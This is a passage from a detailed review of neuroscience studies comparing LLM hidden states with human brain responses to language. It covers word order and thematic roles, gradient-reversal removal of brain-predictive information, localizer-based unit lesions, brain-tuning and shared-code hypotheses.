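The training language also matters. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared two LLMs of the same size and design on the *Little Prince* recordings. LLaMA-2-7B, trained mostly on English, reached 85% of the noise ceiling for English listeners and 50% for Chinese listeners. Baichuan2-7B, trained mostly on Chinese, reached 59% and 85%. We treat the exact figures with caution because the study reports an average correlation of 0.172 for multilingual BERT in English,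 several times higher than anything in Yang and colleagues' network averages. The study's focus on language areas could explain some of that gap. The reversal between the two models is still a good reason to expect an LLM's training data to matter more than its general ability.

We therefore wouldn't expect an LLM to resemble the language network more just because it reasons better or knows more. The language network responds much less to arithmetic than to language, and people with damage to it can often still reason. If LLMs keep gaining abilities that the brain handles elsewhere, their match with the language network should level off, as it did in the Pythia models. Better reasoning could still improve the match with other brain areas, but these studies were not designed to test that.

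The noise ceiling doesn't explain why the match levels off, because AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the models remained below it. The models therefore still fail to predict part of the brain's responses. The models may lack the relevant information, or a linear regression fitted to limited brain data may be unable to extract it. None of these studies included the strongest current LLMs, whose developers don't release the models' hidden states.

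A closed-loop experiment comparing checkpoints would show whether later training adds anything that matters for controlling the language network. Researchers could take a Pythia model at 8 billion tokens and the same model at 300 billion, use each to choose a set of drive and suppress sentences, and test both sets on the same new readers. If both sets worked equally well, the later training wouldn't matter for this kind of control. If the fully trained model's sentences worked better, later training would have made a difference that the level curve, measured on ordinary test sentences, doesn't show.

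## Sentence structure: who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe opposite events. To tell them apart, a reader has to work out who acted (the agent) and who was acted on (the patient), which isn't possible from the word meanings alone.

Stories and passages rarely contain two sentences that use the same words in different roles, so an LLM can predict brain responses to such text fairly well even if its hidden states contain no information about those roles. Earlier results suggest this is a real possibility, since word vectors accounted for much of GPT2-XL's match with the brain, and Parra's small models did about as well after training on shuffled sentences.

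### Changing the words or their order

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues reused the passages and fMRI responses that Schrimpf and colleagues had analysed (*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, 2024). They altered the sentences they gave to GPT2-XL but kept the brain responses to the originals. In some versions they swapped neighbouring words or reversed the whole sentence. In others they kept only certain kinds of words, such as nouns, or replaced the sentence with a paraphrase or a different sentence on the same topic.

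Content words contributed most to predicting the brain response, and word order and function words, such as "the" and "of", contributed much less. A substitute sentence predicted the response better the closer its topic was to the original's.

The shuffled splits in Schrimpf and colleagues' original analysis would favour this result, because a regression can use a sentence's topic, but not its word order, to help identify the passage it came from. Kauf and colleagues report the same pattern under several variations of their method, so a single methodological choice is less likely to explain it. But readers hardly ever need word order to tell the sentences in these passages apart, so word order would have added little to the regression's predictions.

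The overall strength of the brain's response may not depend much on word order. The preprint *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor* cites evidence that the language network responds as strongly to reordered sentences as to normal ones, provided that neighbouring words still go together. Tuckute and colleagues predicted only the average strength of the response in their closed-loop experiment, so they could easily have missed any sensitivity to who did what to whom. Two sentences can produce equally strong responses but different patterns across voxels, and researchers can find that difference only by comparing the patterns.

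### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares brain and model representations without fitting a regression. For every pair of sentences, researchers measure the distance between the two voxel patterns in the brain and the distance between the two representations in the model. They then correlate the two lists of distances.

This example uses three sentences: A, "The dog bit the man"; B, "The man bit the dog"; and C, "The hound nipped the gentleman". The distances below are invented.

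| Pair | Brain | Word averages | LLM | Role model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: same words, roles swapped | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A and C: new words, same roles | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B and C: new words, roles swapped | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Rank correlation with the brain | | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging the word vectors gives A and B the same position, but the brain puts them far apart, so the correlation with the brain is negative. The LLM separates A from B, but less than it separates A from C, and its correlation is zero. The role model puts the pairs in the same order as the brain.

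RSA can compare very different kinds of models, including ones that don't produce a list of numbers, because it needs only the distances. But unlike an encoding model, it has no weights to fit, so it can't pick out a few useful units from a hidden state and ignore the rest.

### An fMRI study with swapped roles

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18. One group starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director." Some sentences in the group add details or replace a word, as in "The cameraman sold the equipment to the director." Others swap the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment." The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs. In 918 of these, both sentences come from the same group and share many words.

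Thirty-nine people read each sentence, usually four times, in a 7-tesla scanner. The researchers excluded seven for low scores on comprehension questions and two for moving too much, which left 30. They compared the brain patterns with four main kinds of model, adjusting for differences in sentence length:

- The word-average model averages the vectors of a sentence's words and ignores their order.
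- The transformer score is the average result for five models with the same basic design as LLMs: ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and an OpenAI embedding model.
- The graph model turns each sentence into a network of concepts and relations, then counts the connections that two networks share.
- The role model, VerbNet-CN, uses GPT-4 to label eight roles, such as agent, patient and location. It then compares agent with agent, patient with patient and so on, and gives the verb the most weight.

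Across all 5,778 pairs, every model correlated positively with activity in the language network, and the transformers did no better than word averages (a difference of 0.001). Most of these pairs have different words, so word meanings are enough to separate them. The results for the 918 pairs within groups were very different. The table also gives each model's correlation with similarity ratings from a separate online survey.

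| Model | Language network | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word averages | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph model | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Role model | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate each pair | | 0.838 |

The researchers had predicted before the study how the word averages, transformers and role model would rank, and the differences between them were highly significant. The negative correlations come from the design, in which many of the pairs with nearly identical words have swapped roles. A model that tracks mainly words gives these pairs high similarity scores, while the brain patterns for them are relatively different. The transformers gave swapped pairs about the same similarity scores as pairs in which only a word or some details had changed.

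Even the role model's correlation, 0.070, is small. Brain patterns from one person are noisy, and without a noise ceiling it is hard to tell whether that is a good score. The study is therefore better evidence of how the models rank than of how closely any of them matches the brain.

Sensitivity to roles was spread across the language network. The ordering of models was the same in every part, with somewhat larger effects in the temporal areas than in the frontal ones. Frankland and Greene found in 2015 that neighbouring parts of the left temporal cortex separately track the agent and the patient, as Dolan (2026) describes in *Human brains track who did what to whom*. Fodor and colleagues compared whole sentences, so their results don't show where the brain represents each role.

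The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B layer by layer. The second and third layers after the input layers had slightly positive correlations, and all later layers had negative ones. Similarities in the early layers mostly followed sentence length and appearance, which probably explains their positive correlations.

### The reviewers' objections

*eLife*'s editors and reviewers assessed an earlier version, *When word order matters* (2025). They called the finding "valuable" and the evidence "solid", but thought some analyses could be more thorough.

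The most serious objection to the brain result is that some of the match may come from how the sentences look on the screen. A reviewer of *When word order matters* pointed out that the structure-based models matched the visual cortex best, and matched other areas less well after the researchers controlled for visual activity. Early visual areas respond to a sentence's appearance and shouldn't distinguish a dog that bites from one that gets bitten.

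With that control, the order of the four models and the sign of the role model's positive correlation stayed the same, while the transformers' correlations fell. A purely visual explanation is therefore unlikely for the role model. The evidence for the graph model is weaker, because its highest correlation was in the visual cortex and a different way of comparing the same graphs gave a much lower score.

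The same reviewer suggested analysing the swapped pairs separately because they best control for appearance. The researchers declined, replying that the relevant comparison is between types of pairs and that a smaller set would have less statistical power. Both points are reasonable, but a test limited to pairs with identical words and different roles would have tied the result more directly to roles.

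Another reviewer argued that a low RSA correlation doesn't mean that transformers fail to encode sentence structure. Fodor and colleagues agree, and make the weaker claim that transformers don't organize sentence meaning as the brain does.

### Missing roles or a small share of the hidden state

The transformers may score low because they don't represent roles, or because they represent them in directions that have little influence on overall similarity.

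The study's data favour the second explanation. Human similarity ratings showed almost no correlation with the brain patterns for the 918 pairs, yet the raters surely knew who had brought what to whom. The researchers suggest that comparing two sentences side by side is a different task from reading one at a time. Whatever the reason, a poor match with these brain patterns isn't a reliable sign that a person or a model has missed the roles.

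GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's better than any other model's, and the role-based model relied on GPT-4 to label the roles. AMRBart is an even more direct example because its developers trained it to encode graphs that state who did what. It presumably represents roles, but it too correlated negatively with the brain.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first two numbers in a hidden state depend on the words and the third depends on the roles:

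| Sentence | Hidden state | Cosine similarity to A |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The dog bit the man." | (3, 4, 0.5) | 1 |
| B: "The man bit the dog." | (3, 4, −0.5) | 0.98 |
| C: "The hound nipped the gentleman." | (4, 3, 0.5) | 0.96 |

Cosine similarity, the usual measure in these studies, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. By this measure, A is more similar to B than to C, although the third number separates the roles perfectly. Fodor and colleagues standardized the units so that none could dominate, but if only 20 of 1,000 units tracked roles, they would still have only about 2% of the weight. Brain-relevant information could well be in a similarly small share of units, since Paris and Finn needed only 1–3% of the dimensions to predict brain responses.

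For ERNIE 2.0 and Llama 3, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all the tokens, which can remove all role information. Suppose an LLM adds 1 to a unit for the agent and subtracts 1 for the patient. The unit then averages zero in both sentences about the dog and the man, even though the hidden state for "dog" differs between them. Real LLMs mix information between words, so some of the difference probably survives, but the average may understate it considerably.

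### Looking for roles inside LLMs

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied roles in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Persimmon, without using brain data. They compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with passive versions that keep the roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and active versions that swap them ("The author saved the lawyer").

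In all four LLMs, the original sentence was closer to the swapped version than to the passive one, whereas people rated the passive version as more similar. Grammatical form therefore affects these hidden states more than roles do, which fits the result from Fodor and colleagues. Most of the *eLife* study's models were built or fine-tuned to produce sentence embeddings, so this result adds evidence of a similar weakness in LLMs trained only to predict words.

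Denning and colleagues then checked whether any subset of units contained role information. They wrote 1,200 sentences using 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a linear classifier to detect whether two sentences had the same roles, and tested it on structures that were not in its training data. They found little evidence of role information in the hidden units.

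The classifier's task may have been part of the problem, because its input was the difference between two hidden states. If a unit's value is 1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does, the difference is 0 for matching roles and either 2 or −2 for opposite roles. No single cutoff separates 0 from both 2 and −2. Training a classifier to name the agent of each sentence would be a simpler test. Earlier studies did decode roles from LLMs, but mostly using natural text, where the words alone often indicate the agent.

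The researchers had more success finding role information in attention heads, the components that set how much each token draws on every other token. They tested these only in BERT, where some heads reliably distinguished matching from opposite roles across different grammatical structures. BERT computes its attention weights from the hidden states of individual tokens, so those hidden states together must contain the role information. The hidden-unit test used a single token to represent the whole sentence, which may be why it found so little.

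LLMs also track how words group into phrases and sentences. Fang (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, looked for this grouping in six LLMs and in recordings from electrodes inside the brain. In frequency tagging, people might hear four words a second in sentences that all have the form "Old dogs chase cats", so that a new phrase begins twice a second and a new sentence once a second. Brain activity that repeats at those slower rates is a sign that the listener is grouping the words. Researchers can look for the same rhythms in an LLM's units, counting in words instead of seconds.

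Fang found that the LLMs handle syntax in comparable layers, while the brain uses different regions for different levels of structure. The LLMs matched the left hemisphere better than the right. Gemma 2 matched the brain better than Gemma did, but Llama 3.1 matched it less well than Llama 2, so newer models were not consistently closer to the brain. These results concern how words are grouped into phrases, not who did what to whom. "Old cats chase dogs" has the same rhythm as "Old dogs chase cats", so an LLM could track every phrase and still confuse which animal is chasing the other.

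An encoding model could test whether LLMs contain the role information that the brain uses. Fodor and colleagues have released their recordings, so researchers could fit a regression on five of the six groups of sentences and test it on the sixth. The regression would have to predict how the voxel pattern changes when the cameraman and the director swap places. If it succeeded with individual tokens' hidden states but not with their averages, the low RSA scores would come largely from how researchers summarize a sentence. A failure would be harder to interpret, because 108 sentences may be too few to find a small set of role directions.

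## Removing or damaging brain-related parts of a model

In closed-loop experiments, researchers change the text and measure how the brain responds. In other experiments, they remove the information in an LLM that predicts brain activity, or switch off units picked with a test from neuroscience, and measure what the LLM can still do. If an LLM relies on features it shares with the brain, losing them should make it worse at something.

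### Training a model to predict the brain badly

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried to remove brain-predictive information from three small LLMs: BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*, all shown one word at a time.

They gave each LLM two outputs. One predicts words as usual. The other, the brain head, is a linear regression that predicts voxels in language areas. Training then repeats these steps:

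1. The LLM reads a short passage and computes its hidden states.
2. Both outputs make predictions from those hidden states, and each prediction gets an error score, called a loss.
3. Training adjusts the brain head's weights to improve its predictions.
4. Training also works backward from each loss to find out how the LLM's own parameters contributed to it. On the way back from the brain head, a gradient reversal layer multiplies this signal by −1, so the LLM's parameters change in the direction that makes brain prediction worse.
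5. The signal from the word output keeps its sign, so the same parameters also change to keep word prediction accurate.

For the LLM's parameters, each step is therefore

change = −η (0.1 × gradient of word loss − 10 × gradient of brain loss)

where η is the step size, and the minus sign inside the brackets is the reversal. Suppose that raising one parameter slightly would raise the squared correlation between predicted and measured responses from 0.36 to 0.37. Ordinary training on the brain data would raise that parameter. With gradient reversal, training lowers it, unless this harms word prediction too much. The brain head then adjusts to use whatever information is left, and the LLM learns to remove that too.

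The brain loss is the negative of the squared correlation. Squaring matters because training the LLM to lower the plain correlation could move it from 0.6 to −0.6 without removing any information, since a new regression could flip the sign.

For comparison, Merlin and Toneva trained a second version of each LLM the same way, but with the fMRI images in shuffled order, so the brain head had no real relationship to learn. They compared the two versions only for participants for whom brain prediction had dropped significantly and word prediction on held-out text did not differ significantly.

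### Which language tasks suffered

The researchers tested both versions on more than 200 datasets covering syntax, semantics, morphology (the forms of words), reasoning and discourse (how sentences connect). In one morphology task, a small classifier must use the hidden states to detect that "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is ungrammatical. They ran each test six times per model and counted one version as better only when the two differed significantly.

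| LLM and text | People with a significant drop in brain prediction | Overall loss on language tasks | Areas with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | p < 0.001 | All five |
| BERT, stories | 6 of 6 | p < 0.01 | Syntax, semantics |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | p = 0.055 | None |
| GPT-2, stories | 3 of 6 | Inconsistent | None |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | p < 0.001 | Syntax, semantics |
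| Llama, stories | Unclear | p < 0.001 | Syntax, morphology |

(For the last row, the paper reports a drop in eight people, although only six read the stories.)

Performance fell on syntax in four of the six cases, semantics in three, morphology in two, and reasoning and discourse in one each. Averaged over all six, the overall loss was significant, but the losses in individual areas were not. GPT-2 gave the weakest results. With the stories, the removal failed for half the participants, so we wouldn't expect much of a loss. With *Harry Potter*, it worked for seven of eight participants, but the loss was still just short of significance.

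Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain misalignment "substantially impairs" performance, but a win rate measures how often one model beats another, not by how much. If a classifier's accuracy barely varies across six runs, a gap of half a percentage point can count as a win.

These tests also measure what a classifier can read out of the hidden states, not what the LLM does with them. The LLM's word prediction did not measurably worsen, at least on held-out parts of the same texts. This is arguably evidence that the LLM did not need the removed information to predict words, its main task, but it isn't strong evidence, because training was designed to preserve word prediction and may have moved the information elsewhere. The brain head was linear and read only the last layer, so the information could survive in earlier layers or in a form that a linear regression can't use.

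### Brain information or general language information

Brain responses correlate with many ordinary properties of text, so using gradient reversal to weaken a model's match with the brain also damages its representations of those properties. Even a large drop in performance on language tasks would therefore not show that the weaker match caused the drop.

A short calculation shows how much. Suppose the removal works perfectly, so that no linear combination of hidden units correlates with a voxel's response. Let ρ be the correlation between that response and some property of the text, such as the number of nouns. A linear readout of the property can then reach a correlation of at most

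√(1 − ρ²)

If ρ is 0.6, the limit is 0.8, even if the LLM represented the number of nouns perfectly before. If ρ is 0.2, which is more realistic for one noisy voxel, the limit is 0.98 and the damage is slight. But the brain head predicts many voxels at once, and together they can track a property much more closely than any single voxel can. The limit holds whether the brain responds to nouns or to something that tends to occur with them.

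The shuffled recordings don't rule this out. They control for the extra text and the reversal procedure, but they have no stable relation to the words, so the LLM has almost nothing to remove. A stronger control would remove a signal that is unrelated to the brain but just as easy to predict from the hidden states. Researchers could build artificial voxels from random mixtures of properties such as word frequency, sentence length and part of speech, with added noise. If removing these hurt performance on the language tasks as much as removing the real voxels did, the damage would come from losing linguistic information in general. The brain data would have identified information that is especially important for those tasks if removing the real voxels hurt performance more.

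It would also help to subtract the effects of word length, surprisal and position from the recordings before training. In the *Harry Potter* data, every word stayed on the screen for half a second, so word rate was constant and can't explain the result, but word length and surprisal still varied.

Until someone runs these controls, the result fits two explanations equally well. The LLM's linguistic knowledge may depend on features it shares with the brain, or brain recordings may be one of many signals that correlate with linguistic knowledge. The studies of training checkpoints are ambiguous in the same way.

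### Finding language units with a brain localizer

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a neuroscience task, the language localizer, to choose units in LLMs without using brain recordings. They gave the models 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve nonwords, measured every unit in the output of every layer, and ranked the units by how reliably they were more active for sentences than for nonwords. GPT2-XL has 76,800 such units, so the top 1% is 768.

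They then switched off the top units in ten LLMs and tested grammar and general language understanding on three benchmarks. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen units and averaged the results over three random draws. The table gives the average score on the three benchmarks, in percent.

| LLM | Intact | 1% random units off | 0.125% language units off | 1% language units off |
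|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.7 | 60.3 | 45.4 | 38.2 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 69.3 | 36.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 77.1 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 |
| Average of ten LLMs | 73.3 | 70.9 | 61.0 | 44.8 |

LLaMA-2 13B scored 51% on a grammar benchmark after losing 1% of its language units, where guessing gives 50%. Mistral 7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after losing a random 1% of its units. Without its language units, it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". GPT2-XL, the LLM used in the first closed-loop experiment, was the least affected of the ten models and scored 75% on the grammar benchmark.

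The language units also responded somewhat like the human language network. They were most active for sentences, less active for scrambled words and for grammatical sentences made of nonwords, and least active for scrambled nonwords. They also responded more strongly to ordinary language than to arithmetic or computer code.

The same approach worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues used brain localizers for difficult mental effort and for reasoning about other people's beliefs. They found units specialized for mental effort in only three of ten LLMs, and units specialized for reasoning about beliefs in four.

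### What switching off a unit can prove

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that the researchers switched units off by setting them to zero. This can give a unit a value it almost never has, which may disrupt the LLM even if the unit carries little information. Some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and zeroing those can severely disrupt the LLM. Hanna and colleagues argue that the localizer may have found these outliers instead of a language network.

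A few outliers could explain why Gemma 2B lost 24 points when AlKhamissi and colleagues switched off just 46 units. Sun, Chen and colleagues ruined LLaMA2-7B by zeroing four huge values.

The localizer ranks units by a t-value, which divides the difference between a unit's responses to sentences and nonwords by how much those responses vary, so a unit doesn't rank highly just because its values are large. But a highly ranked unit could also happen to have an enormous value on the first token of a text, and zeroing the unit everywhere would erase that value. The random control matches the number of units but not the size of their values. Setting the language units to their average values, or comparing them with random units whose values are similarly large, would largely settle whether the damage comes from erasing large values.

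To avoid zeroing, Hanna and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces some of the values an LLM computes for one sentence with values from a similar sentence. The LLM should predict "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". They patched in values from "The key on the cabinet" and checked whether the prediction moved toward "is". They used this method to look for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the LLM's performance on a task.

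They did this in five LLMs for five tasks about the form of language and five about using it, such as recalling a country's capital. Circuits for different form tasks had a median overlap of 0.15. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 26. The median overlap between a form circuit and a use circuit was 0.11, so there was no clear sign of a single language network. But form circuits worked better on other form tasks than on use tasks, which suggests that they share some mechanisms.

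Narrower contrasts may reveal more overlap. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) chose units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and found that several kinds of agreement relied on the same units. These paired sentences are much more alike than a sentence and a string of nonwords, so the contrast is less likely to reflect irrelevant differences.

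The choice of control can also change the conclusion. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) compared switching off units found with the localizers for mental effort and beliefs with switching off random units or the units least active during the localizer task. The localized units were not significantly more important than the controls. On a mathematics benchmark, switching off the least active units did the most damage. Switching off units from the arithmetic localizer also hurt reasoning about beliefs more than switching off units from the belief localizer did.

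*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reported more positive results. Across 20 LLMs, units localized with belief tasks generally contributed to understanding what speakers mean beyond their literal words. The belief localizer that Jamaa and colleagues used has only ten stories of each kind, which may be too few to identify the right units. The sentence localizer has 240 items of each kind and gave consistent results in all ten LLMs, so these failures cast less doubt on it.

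### Language units and human voxels

The language units that an LLM needs may not be the units that predict a voxel's response. The localizer selects units whose average activation differs between sentences and nonwords, but an encoding model has to predict differences among sentences. Suppose one unit has the value 5 for every sentence and 0 for every string of nonwords. The localizer would select it, but it can't help predict that a voxel responds more to "Turin loves me not, nor will," than to "We were sitting on the couch." A second unit might separate concrete sentences from abstract ones and predict the voxel well, yet the localizer would miss it if its average were the same for sentences and nonwords.

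AlKhamissi and colleagues tested whether their language units predict brain responses better than randomly chosen units, using Tuckute and colleagues' 1,000 baseline sentences and, with contiguous splits, the short passages. The language units did better only when the number of units was small. For the 1,000 sentences, the advantage was significant up to 0.25% of units (192 in GPT2-XL) and disappeared at 0.5% and 1%. For the passages, it was significant only up to 0.0625% (48 units).

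A large enough random sample of units therefore predicts brain activity about as well as the top language units. This holds at 1% of the LLM's units, although removing that random 1% hardly affects the LLM's language. Brain-predictive information seems to be spread widely across the LLM, beyond the units whose removal destroys its grammar. The LLM may still use this information in the other units. If hundreds of units carry copies of it, the LLM could depend on it and still work well after losing any small group of them.

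This experiment did not switch off the language units and then refit the encoding model on the remaining units, which would connect the two results. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, ran a similar test on parameters instead of units. In six LLMs, they zeroed the 1% of parameters that mattered most across English, Chinese and French, then predicted the *Little Prince* recordings. The average correlation fell by 60%, and the intact LLMs also outperformed versions with random parameters removed.

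However, this lesion almost destroyed the LLMs. In Qwen2.5-7B, average surprisal on ordinary text rose from 1.9 to 15.1, which is much worse than the roughly 11.9 expected from guessing evenly among its approximately 150,000 tokens, so it's unsurprising that the damaged model's hidden states predicted the brain badly. Removing random parameters is too mild a control. A fairer control would damage the LLM in some other way until its surprisal was equally high.

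Cui and colleagues also removed parameters that mattered mainly for one language, and the LLMs still largely worked. Removing the English parameters worsened predictions of brain activity mainly for English listeners. This rules out general damage as the explanation, but each group heard the story in its own language. If the removal damages how an LLM processes English text, its predictions for people listening to English will get worse regardless of how their brains process language.

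The results of such lesions also depend on how researchers choose what to remove. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked neurons in 17 LLMs by how much changing each one would affect the model's errors. Removing the neurons for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the neurons for English did not reliably hurt English more. Ranking the neurons another way reversed this asymmetry. A neuron can be very active for a language without being important to how the LLM processes that language.

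### Perturbing and training models as organisms

In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (June 2026), Mariya Toneva argues for making such interventions routine. She notes that researchers did not build LLMs to test a theory of the brain and often don't know how the models work, so she proposes studying them as biologists study mice or fruit flies, by altering them and observing what changes.

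In Toneva's best example, LLMs trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. Longer written words usually have more speech sounds, so an LLM that represents the number of letters will match a brain area that tracks sounds. When Toneva's group located and removed the information about word length in an LLM, the model could no longer predict auditory cortex activity.

Removing one named property is more informative than removing everything that predicts the brain, because it shows that the match depended on that property. But researchers have to suspect the right property first. Toneva acknowledges that her group caught this error only because scientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. For brain areas that are less well understood, sparse autoencoder features could supply candidates to remove.

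Researchers can also fine-tune an LLM on brain recordings so that it predicts brain activity better, which Toneva calls brain-tuning. Merlin and Toneva did this by training a third version of each LLM without the reversal layer. This version did significantly better on the language tasks than the version trained on shuffled recordings in all six cases, and better than the original LLM in four.

The first comparison is hard to interpret because the two versions differ in two ways. One was trained on real recordings without reversal, and the other on shuffled recordings with reversal, which may have harmed it. The second is hard to interpret because the original LLM had no extra training on the text. The tuned versions beat it in all three cases with the longer set of stories but in only one of three with *Harry Potter*. The longer set provided more brain data and more text, and either may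 have helped. Training on shuffled recordings without reversal would separate these explanations.

The evidence that brain-tuning carries over to new brains is stronger, though it comes from speech models. In *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG*, Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026) fine-tuned WavLM on fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to about 18 to 20 hours of stories. They then used the tuned model to predict the podcast listeners' electrode recordings. Predictions improved throughout the brain, including for signals much too fast for fMRI to measure, and the gains grew with the amount of fMRI data.

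The test used different listeners, different stories and a different recording method, so WavLM can't have learned only the quirks of one scanner or three people. But the gains were small, with unexplained variation falling by about 1.2% for slow signals and 0.6% for faster ones. The largest improvements were in the auditory cortex, so much of what WavLM learned may concern sound more than meaning. The choice of brain area also affects what a model learns. In *BrainWavLM* (2025), tuning made WavLM's outputs relate more to meaning, while tuning on the auditory cortex alone gave better predictions of low-level responses there.

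Steering may also improve reasoning. A review by Xie and Alanwar (2026), *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describes work that shifted the hidden states of ten LLMs along directions shared with fMRI recordings of people doing tasks. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose by up to 13 percentage points. As with the earlier attempt to steer LLaMA-3, this doesn't show that the LLMs normally rely on those directions.

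If an ordinary LLM predicts brain activity, its training on text must have produced the information the regression uses. After brain-tuning, which trains the LLM on brain recordings, a better match shows that the LLM can learn from those recordings, but not what it had learned from text alone. The brain-tuned LLM may still be a better tool for studying the brain.

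## What a brain prediction can prove about a model

Researchers who agree on how well LLMs predict brain activity still disagree about why. Some think LLMs and brains represent language in the same kind of code. Others think LLMs pick up features of language that help with almost any task, including predicting brain scans. More cautious researchers treat a good prediction mainly as a reason to run further tests on the model.

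### A shared code for language

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that LLMs represent language in a population code, that the brain probably shares this code, and that both acquire it by learning the statistical patterns of language in context. In a population code, the pattern of activity across many units carries the information. Each unit takes part in many patterns, and no single unit stands for a word or a rule. Similar meanings have similar patterns, so a system can interpret a new sentence from where its pattern falls among familiar ones.

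In their view, a linear encoding model shows that an LLM captures some features of the text that brain activity also encodes, but doesn't by itself show that the brain has a similar architecture or algorithm. They also warn that a feature researchers can decode from an LLM, such as grammatical structure, need not drive the LLM's computations. They claim only that the brain and the LLM have a similar format, a distributed code with many dimensions.

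Some of the evidence comes from electrodes dense enough to record a pattern of activity for each word. A linear mapping from LLM hidden states predicted these patterns in the inferior frontal gyrus for words that were not used to fit it. Single neurons in language areas also respond to mixtures of linguistic features, much as LLM units do. Hidden states from the speech model Whisper predicted electrode activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation far better than labels for phonemes and parts of speech did.

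That last comparison depends on which labels the researchers include. Shimizu and colleagues' broader feature set accounted for most of what speech models explain. Nastase himself notes in *Open reviews* that answers to the 35 yes/no questions about stories predict fMRI responses about as well as LLM hidden states do. So phoneme and part-of-speech labels leave a lot out, but a few better-chosen features can do nearly as well as an LLM.

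A shared format is also a fairly weak similarity, because two systems can both use population codes and encode quite different things. Nastase and colleagues point out that population codes are found almost everywhere in the brain, including in areas for vision and movement.

### One encoding model for many languages

*Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for a more specific claim. *Nature Neuroscience* published the full study in November 2026, according to *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026).

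The researchers used brain recordings of people listening to a short passage in one of 12 languages. Using hidden states from 20 multilingual LLMs, they fitted encoding models on all but one language and predicted the language network's response to the one left out. The predictions were reliably better than chance, even across language families. In a second test, they fitted encoding models on existing recordings, including some of people reading Tuckute and colleagues' English sentences, and successfully predicted the responses of people listening to passages in nine other languages.

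This is a harder test than predicting new text in the same language. The weights w stay fixed while the spelling, sounds and word order change, so a regression that relied on a quirk of English would probably fail. Word length and frequency didn't explain the result, and the researchers found no evidence that similar grammar or sounds did. The predictions carried over best with LLMs that give translations of the same sentence similar hidden states. De Varda and colleagues conclude that the shared component is mainly meaning. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* reached a similar conclusion from people listening to a story in English, Chinese or French.

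Surprisal could also carry over between languages. The language network responds more to surprising text, presumably in every language, and a multilingual LLM may represent surprisal in much the same way in all of them. The conference abstract mentions controls for length and frequency but not for surprisal.

Nastase reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews* and found the results compelling, but raised several concerns about the method. The researchers used an English task to locate every participant's language network, which could favour voxels that respond similarly to different languages. They also excluded participants whose responses didn't correlate positively with those of others who heard the same language. Nastase thought this might have removed two thirds of the original sample. The published version may have addressed some of these points.

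We think his concern about averaging matters most here. The researchers averaged over voxels, areas and people, so the encoding models had only one response to predict at each moment, as in Tuckute and colleagues' experiment. The study therefore provides good evidence that something in multilingual LLMs tracks the brain's response across languages, but little evidence about whether the two share a code with many dimensions.

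### Features that are useful for many tasks

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer a different explanation. They compared how well 97 sets of features predicted fMRI responses in five people who had listened to about five hours of stories. The features were of the same kinds as in Antonello and colleagues' 2021 study. Antonello and Huth then asked what else the most successful sets were good at.

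| What the feature set predicts | Correlation with brain prediction accuracy |
|---|---|
| The next word | 0.85 |
| The other feature sets | 0.86 |
| Hidden states of an English-to-German translation model | 0.78 |

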